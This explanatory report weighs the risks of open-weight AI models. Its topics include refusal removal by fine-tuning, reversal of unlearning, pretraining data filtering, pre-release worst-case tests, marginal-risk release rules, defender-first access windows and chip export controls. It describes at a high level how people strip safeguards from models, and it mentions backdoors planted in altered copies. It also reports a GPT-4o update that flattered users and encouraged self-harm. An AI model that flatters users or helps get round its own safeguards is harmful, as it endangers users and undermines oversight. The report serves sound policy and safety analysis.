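A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, ban users, update the model and withdraw it. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that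 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

The publisher of an open model can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. It can supply filters that check inputs and outputs, but anyone running the model can switch them off. It can also build an identifying "fingerprint" into the weights to help investigators trace altered copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, notes that fingerprints are harder to maintain in open models than in hosted ones. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly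 prohibited.

### Why users can remove trained refusals

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Refusal training, which comes later and is much shorter, changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can train the model further, rewarding it for complying, and make the knowledge accessible again. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before releasing it, and the refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

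Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a model after training. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that others have reversed it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for ordinary work, and standard tests often miss the change. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

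### Whom removable safeguards still stop

Making refusals laborious to get around still helps, because many potential misusers won't make the effort. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to an AI company's. A refusal will stop some ordinary users, particularly opportunistic misusers who give up after a few attempts, but it is a minor obstacle to the other groups.

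That protection shrinks when a skilled person removes the refusals and publishes the altered copy, because an ordinary user then only has to find and download it. People have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Altered copies of the largest language models are harder to pass around, because most people would need a hosting company to run them, which could refuse.

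Refusals also hinder security analysts and biologists who have good reasons for asking. They could use a copy with the refusals removed, but whoever altered it might have added a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). A cautious hospital may therefore put up with refusals that a reckless criminal avoids by using such a copy. Removable refusals make most sense where the likely misusers are casual and few people have a legitimate need for the answer. They offer very little protection against an organised group that wants a weapon.

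### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learned something, retraining has to teach it from the beginning rather than recover what is already there. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving knowledge out in this way makes a safeguard last longer. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

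The filter had two stages. First, a program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. A small language model then read the flagged documents and returned harmless ones to the training set. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the program flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Even the two-stage filter needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

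The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because a model that always picked the longest answer would have got 46 per cent of the original set right. On a harder version, where the models judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

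O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the removed topics. They used the whole set twice, for a total of 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled one of those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

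The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a determined group could easily run it for longer. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get. The documents and questions they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. The cost and expertise required would deter many small groups but not a state.

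Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages used together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model, but a novice might be able to find a scientific paper and still need help to understand it.

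These models were small, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering, because language models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information.

Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the biology text in several of gpt-oss's training sets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This is probably because the remaining half still contained most of the same facts. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the subject altogether.

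### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

Moonshot tried a similar approach with cybersecurity. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in a later stage of reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general programming tasks.

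Moonshot compared versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks without the cuts to its hacking skills, and 81 per cent in the published version. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

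The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the published version still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. The comparison doesn't show how quickly an attacker could restore the missing skill. Defenders publish a lot about software flaws, so training material for restoring it would be much easier to find than material on biological weapons.

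Dangerous biological knowledge includes many specific facts that appear in a small proportion of training documents, and a developer can remove most of those documents without making the model worse at law or mathematics. Hacking, by contrast, draws on skills that every good programming model needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, spotting mistakes and testing whether a change works. Removing everything that teaches those skills would ruin the model for its main customers.

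Hacking also depends on persistence and planning. After OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking, the model still failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These problems have little to do with security, so a developer that fixes them for ordinary office work will probably also make the model better at hacking, even if it never trains the model on security material.

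### What open weights offer in return

Some of the features that prevent a developer from controlling an open model also make people want one. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company. A user with a poor internet connection can work offline, and a government can keep a service going after a foreign supplier withdraws. Other developers can adapt a model to a language or profession that a large company would neglect. Hugging Face's staff relied on this kind of local control when they used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on their systems.

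Researchers also need weights to study how models work internally and to check developers' claims. With the weights, they can examine the calculations behind an answer and alter the model to see what changes. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models so that others could study filtering.

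The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of advanced open-weight models and had to infer the models' value from research on open-source software and open science. Developers can provide some of the research benefits without publishing weights by giving vetted researchers deeper access, but users would still depend on the developer and wouldn't have full privacy.

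### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can't control how users alter a model after its weights are published, but it can try the most dangerous alterations itself beforehand. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss in 2025. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another for hacking, using 264 security puzzles.

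The biology version improved substantially. It beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It narrowly beat OpenAI's hosted o3 model on one of the company's four biology tests and lost on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models were about equal. Training for hacking helped much less. In simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints.

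OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below that level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Testing the retrained model was a much better basis for a release decision than checking how often the unaltered model refused. But the conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, and open models have since become much better at hacking.

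Even a thorough test can underestimate the danger. OpenAI had limited specialist data, and people can retrain the same weights with better methods years later. The result also depends on who the developer assumes will do the retraining, because a model that offers a state programme nothing new might still help a small group considerably. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to state the adversary's assumed skills, money and time before testing begins.

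A developer can also delay publishing the weights while it tests the model under supervision. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, it could still have withdrawn the model.

### Marginal risk as a test for release

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss also depended on a comparison with other open models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well, so Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add only a little biological risk. The comparison probably underestimated the other models' abilities, because the team had not retrained them as it had gpt-oss.

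Moonshot also justified the release by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with other models. It did not want open models to extend the limits of hacking ability, and it said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the published model scored 81 per cent, below the 85.7 per cent scored by DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, so the cuts may have reduced its marginal risk more than their modest size suggests.

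Judging a release by its marginal risk means counting only the risk it adds to that of existing technologies, so a model isn't blamed for information that anyone can already find with a search engine. The Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* reports that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, and found too little evidence to say how much open models such as Llama 2 added.

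Its weakness is that each release can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 attempts at some attack would succeed without AI. A rule allows developers to publish a model if it adds no more than 10 successes per 1,000 attempts to the number already possible with the best open model. Five developers then publish models one after another.

| Release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
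|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | – | – |
| A | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 37 | 9 | 17 |
| C | 45 | 8 | 25 |
| D | 54 | 9 | 34 |
| E | 63 | 9 | 43 |

All five releases comply with the rule, yet the success rate has more than tripled. Whether a model complies also depends on which models were published before it. If nobody had published model C, model D would have added 17 successes and broken the rule.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with earlier open releases as a "slippery slope". Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for relying on a "moving target" without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability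 within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

One remedy is to compare every release with the world before modern AI, as the table's last column does. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it clearly. A developer or regulator using the pre-AI baseline could set a fixed limit. If the limit in the example were 40 successes, models A and B would pass and the other three would fail.

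The main objection to a fixed limit is that it doesn't account for what is already available. Suppose a developer not bound by the limit publishes model C. Blocking a second model of equal ability would not make the public safer, because the success rate would stay at 45. It would also deprive people of whatever the second model does better, and the developers who obeyed the limit would fall behind.

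That reply is strong when the two models are interchangeable. Often they aren't, because the second may be cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and so attract people who would not have tried with the first. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research institute GovAI, adds that harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, probably grows with the number of users, whatever rivals do. It also warns that if one company lowers its safeguards, many others could follow at once. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering lives.

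A developer could use both tests, as OpenAI did, by keeping to a fixed limit except for abilities that are already freely available. In the example, the publisher of model C would then be responsible for breaking the limit, and later developers could match C but not go beyond it. One developer that broke the limit could still raise it for everyone, so this approach works best where rules bind all the developers capable of reaching the limit.

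A fixed limit on harm can also take better defences into account. If defenders repaired enough systems to reduce model C's successes from 45 to 35, the model would fall below the unchanged limit of 40.

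## Whom a delay holds back, and what it buys

A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, but it can choose when to publish and who gets the model first. Withholding a model makes defenders wait as well as attackers. A delay therefore helps most if attackers wait longer than defenders do, or if defenders with early access use the time to make attacks harder.

### Who waits longer

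Commey compares sophisticated adversaries with the many scattered defenders who look after ordinary software and networks, when a developer has shut both groups out of a dual-use model. Adversaries find substitutes by any route at a yearly rate λS, and defenders do so at a yearly rate λD.

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to spend with the capability, giving less weight to time further in the future. The discount rate ρ sets how quickly that weight falls. At the baseline value of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70 per cent as much as access today. A group that finds a substitute at time *T* and keeps it has discounted access worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible values of *T* gives

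discounted time with access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

For adversaries, with a rate of 0.95, this comes to 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 years. For defenders, with a rate of 0.70, it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90 years. If the developer published the model immediately, the figure for everyone would be 1/ρ, or about 2.86 years. The table also includes opportunistic misusers, assuming they never find a substitute while the developer withholds the model.

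| Group | Yearly rate | Access if withheld | Access if released | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 2.09 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| Scattered defenders | 0.70 | 1.90 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| Opportunistic misusers | 0 | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Under the formula, the group with the higher rate always gets more access, whatever the discount rate. Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage over excluded defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. This is plausible in practice, because a state agency can steal weights or buy access through a chain of resellers, while a small hospital has neither the skill nor the legal freedom to do so.

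This result alone doesn't favour release, because release helps the opportunists in the bottom row most. Suppose a year of access lets defenders prevent 10 units of harm, adversaries cause 10 and opportunists cause 1. Release would then prevent about 9.5 units and cause about 10.5, so withholding would be better even though it favours the adversaries. If opportunists caused half as much harm, release would be better by about 0.4 units. Commey also counts the loss from being unable to recall the weights, and a small loss of this kind would make withholding better again.

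The model may also be more useful to one side than the other. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, so after a year, release adds much more to the defenders' chance of having the capability than to the adversaries'. But if the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release still helps the adversaries slightly more.

The case for withholding a model is weakest when the feared adversary is a state that already has an equivalent one. Withholding then denies the model to defenders without reducing what that state can do. The developer would have to justify the restriction by the other misuse it prevents.

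### The race during a head start

A developer can avoid some of this problem with a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else. But the model protects nobody until those defenders have found the flaws, written fixes and installed them. Commey assumes that they finish at a yearly rate μ. The head start works if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model at time τ. The chance of that is

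μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If μ = 3 and λS = 2, defenders need four months on average and adversaries need six. With a six-month window, the chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−2.5)), or about 55 per cent. It can't exceed 60 per cent, however long the window. The table compares this case with two variations and with a much less favourable example from Commey.

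| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Window | Chance of success | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 55% | 60% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 60% | 60% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 6 months | 74% | 75% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% | 11% |

Doubling the window raises the chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it by about 19. In the bottom row, where μ = 0.5 and λS = 4, a year of exclusive access achieves almost nothing because defenders take two years on average to use it.

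The formula describes a single representative deployment, so a real window could work for web browsers and fail for hospital equipment. Commey leaves out fixes that don't work and recipients that leak the model, both of which would lower the chance of success. But the formula also counts any late fix as a failure, although one that arrives a month after the attackers still prevents later attacks.

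### No policy always wins

Commey then compares four release policies in a fuller model that also includes the benefits of wide access, such as privacy, competition and local control. He runs the model with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, records which policy comes out best in each, and then repeats the test with wider ranges for the inputs.

| Policy | Best in the main test | Best with wider ranges |
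|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each policy wins in some cases, but how often depends heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access wins almost a third of the time with the wide ranges but only 7.7 per cent with narrow ones. None of these figures is the probability that a policy is right.

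In the main test, controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. That share fell from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent as adversaries found substitutes faster, and from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the assumed benefits of wide access grew. Two people could therefore agree about how soon attackers will find a substitute and still disagree about release because they value open access differently.

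At Commey's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years narrowly beat immediate release with removable safeguards. But the calculation only considered windows of up to two years, and Commey warns against treating 1.72 as a recommendation. The inputs are all illustrative, and nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how many attackers would gain the capability only through an easy public release, or how long defenders take to turn access into protection. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview provides some evidence on the last of these.

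### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

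By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives some individual results. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

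Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. These figures don't show how many of the flaws only Mythos Preview could have found, because the partners also had much more money to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, after its maintainers had already scanned the code with other AI tools.

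Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 had access then. Partners' fixes also help organisations without access, which reduces the shortfall. Everyone who uses Firefox, for example, benefits when Mozilla fixes it. The partners could do much less for an organisation whose main weakness was its own old software or a badly configured network. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which more security professionals could apply for access.

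### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Companies that control their own code can often fix it quickly. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for them. Open-source software depends more on volunteers, and its maintainers have struggled to keep up.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. The table compares figures for the reports that had reached maintainers by then with those for 22 May, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

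| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still waiting for one tripled. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

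That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are likely to be false alarms. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But after they release a patch, users still have to install it.

The totals should be read with some caution. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked them for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed public ledger listed only 202. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. For 18 flaws, a patch came out before Anthropic reported the problem, which suggests that other people, possibly including attackers, were finding some of the same flaws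 independently.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that were the whole delay, μ would be about 26, and defenders would win the race about 93 per cent of the time against an adversary who needs six months on average. But the average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. Most flaws first wait for a reviewer, then for a maintainer who has time to fix them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

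The US government has tried to speed up the steps before patching. On 14 July the Trump administration opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Staff check and rank the reports they receive, then send them to the companies and agencies that need to act.

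Gold Eagle could reduce duplicate reports and bring the most dangerous flaws to maintainers' attention first. It will help less when a project has nobody free to write the fix. It also needs companies to share what they find, and GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that experts doubt whether companies will trust it enough. Companies may be reluctant partly because unpatched flaws are valuable to spies, and Inside Privacy notes that the order creating Gold Eagle gave the National Security Agency a role in setting it up. The launch announcement gave no figures for faster repairs or reduced harm when Commey reviewed it.

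### The October disclosures

In October 2026 two security teams used AI to find a pair of critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. The teams were from the Californian company Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, and Google's security company Wiz. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but defenders still failed to protect everyone in time.

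PHP's developers had known about one of the two bugs since a security audit in 2024, but nobody then knew how to turn it into a working attack. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the developers also could not agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking other software. Work stopped and restarted over several months. The AI-assisted review in August 2026 made the problem urgent.

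The developers planned to publish a patch on 22 October, but word of the flaws got out, so they released it a day early. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, describes a confused 17 hours. PHP's foundation accused Calif of leaking a video of the attack, and another company, Chainguard, of publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were already using the flaws when the official patch came out, and governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline. According to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government.

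PHP2Shell was part of a wave of software flaws. GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and manage code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw could let an attacker run programs without logging in, and it affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

A published patch can also help attackers, as the tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes showed. Users then have to install the update before attackers can exploit the flaw. Early access helps a software maker fix flaws, but it does little to help a small business install the update in time.

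The wave led Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, to re-examine his long-standing defense of open models. A few weeks earlier he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had by then reached about the same level, and that there was little public sign of new harm in the month since its weights came out. He expected an open Mythos to speed up existing trends in cybercrime rather than cause a sudden jump.

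Lambert was already less confident in dismissing fears about hacking than in dismissing earlier warnings. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that an open model at Mythos's level posed a more concrete danger than the largely hypothetical ones people had associated with GPT-4.

On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability, but still objected to stronger language. He cited, among others, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin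 estimated a 50 per cent chance that people had overstated the model's abilities.

The release of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. A month is a short time for new harm to become visible, and criminals rarely disclose which model they used. More importantly, Anthropic's partners had spent the months before GLM-5.3's release fixing their software. If those fixes made later attacks less effective, the lack of visible harm that month is partly a result of the restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary. Nobody knows how much the fixes helped, since most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch.

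PHP2Shell also provides little evidence about the danger of open weights, because the two teams used hosted models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. It does show how much damage can follow when news of a flaw spreads before the fix.

### Time to adapt, or defences that need no delay

Helen Toner argues for treating the time before a new capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Once the leading developers reach a dangerous capability, she argues, governments and companies should assume that many others will soon have it and use that time to prepare. In her view, even a short delay can be a success.

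In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues distinguish preparations that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. For hacking, a government might deter attackers with a credible threat of prosecution, help companies patch their software, and make sure hospitals can restore their records from backups. Backups help even when an attack uses a previously unknown flaw, so they don't depend on defenders having the best model first.

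Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have less confidence in the delay. They argue that a single leak or foreign release can defeat a defence that relies on keeping models scarce, and that such a defence concentrates the technology in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. They would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target, regardless of who has the model. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand reached a similar view of scarcity in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets their joint warning as an admission that nobody can now confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

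The two positions overlap, since none of the three wants to keep capabilities scarce permanently, and Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in a well-run pause. They disagree mainly about how much a temporary restriction is worth, which depends on how it affects the speed of repairs.

Suppose an open hacking model would cause 20 extra break-ins a month, but immediate release would also help defenders steadily cut that number to 10 over the next six months. Defenders would suffer about 90 extra break-ins in those six months and 10 a month afterwards. Now suppose the developer withholds the model for six months and attackers find no substitute. If defenders make the same repairs in that time, the delay prevents about 90 break-ins and leaves defenders no less secure.

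But if the restriction shuts out so many defenders that they complete only half of those repairs, they will face 15 break-ins a month after release instead of 10. The extra five a month will cancel the benefit of the delay after a year and a half if defenders never catch up, but the delay will still be worthwhile if they catch up within a few months of release.

The Mythos programme supports Toner's view in cases where the recipients had staff and controlled their own code. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks. The earlier finding that firms with access removed about twice as many latent flaws as excluded firms also suggests that early access made a difference. The open-source backlog better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because those projects needed people to review and write patches more than they needed exclusive access. PHP's developers had been warned of one flaw two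 years earlier and still had not agreed on a fix when the AI companies raised the alarm.

Wider access could also bring in more defenders. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open tools let organisations find and patch flaws privately and set their own limits on what an AI agent may do. This is most useful to organisations that have capable staff but are not on a developer's list of partners. It would do little for a maintainer who already has more bug reports than they can handle.

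Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source projects, and not just to a date. This would discourage a developer from describing months of exclusive access as protection when nobody had deployed any defenses. But a developer earns money from controlled access whether or not it improves security, so someone else should probably judge whether the developer has met the milestones. Competitors also won't wait for the milestones before releasing their own models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

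## Choke points outside the developer

After somebody publishes a model as capable as the one a developer withheld, a misuser still needs computers to run it and something to attack. Chip makers, cloud companies, hosting sites, payment firms, DNA suppliers and governments each control something that some misusers need. Whether any of them is a choke point depends on how many parties share that control, how easily a misuser can avoid them, and how much a restriction would burden everyone else.

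### Chip-making and export

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States and its allies can therefore restrict the supply to a whole country by regulating a few companies. The rules mainly target China, so they do little to stop an individual criminal elsewhere.

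The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The government licenses some sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case. The January rule on these licences, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity going to American customers. It also requires buyers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

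Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. Its leaders have agreed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

Until recently a Chinese company could avoid the sales ban by renting the same chips in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, closes part of that gap. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,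 where the agency sees a high risk of smuggling.

The threshold for "significant" shows that the agency wants to prevent Chinese companies from training leading models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing power, at one data centre or a linked group. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 760 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which a 2023 US executive order began to require reports from developers. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a large model, but not enough to train a leading one in a reasonable time. Spreading the work over several unconnected data centres would help it run more copies of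 a model, but would help much less with training, because the chips usually have to exchange data constantly.

These controls have gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. The new rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, although the same chips can train other models. The controls can still hurt the companies they target. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure from the remote-access rule and a simultaneous crackdown on distillation.

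Chip controls can slow the training of future substitutes because nearly every route to a new model needs chips. In the earlier example with three routes and invented rates, ending distillation added only one month to the average wait. A chip shortage that halved the rates of all three routes would add five months.

Chip export controls have no effect on weights already in circulation. Halting all chip exports would not delete anyone's copy of Kimi K3 or switch off the computers that run it. The controls also take time to affect future models, because developers can keep training on the chips they have. They are therefore more useful against a model that might come out in two years than against a dangerous one published last month.

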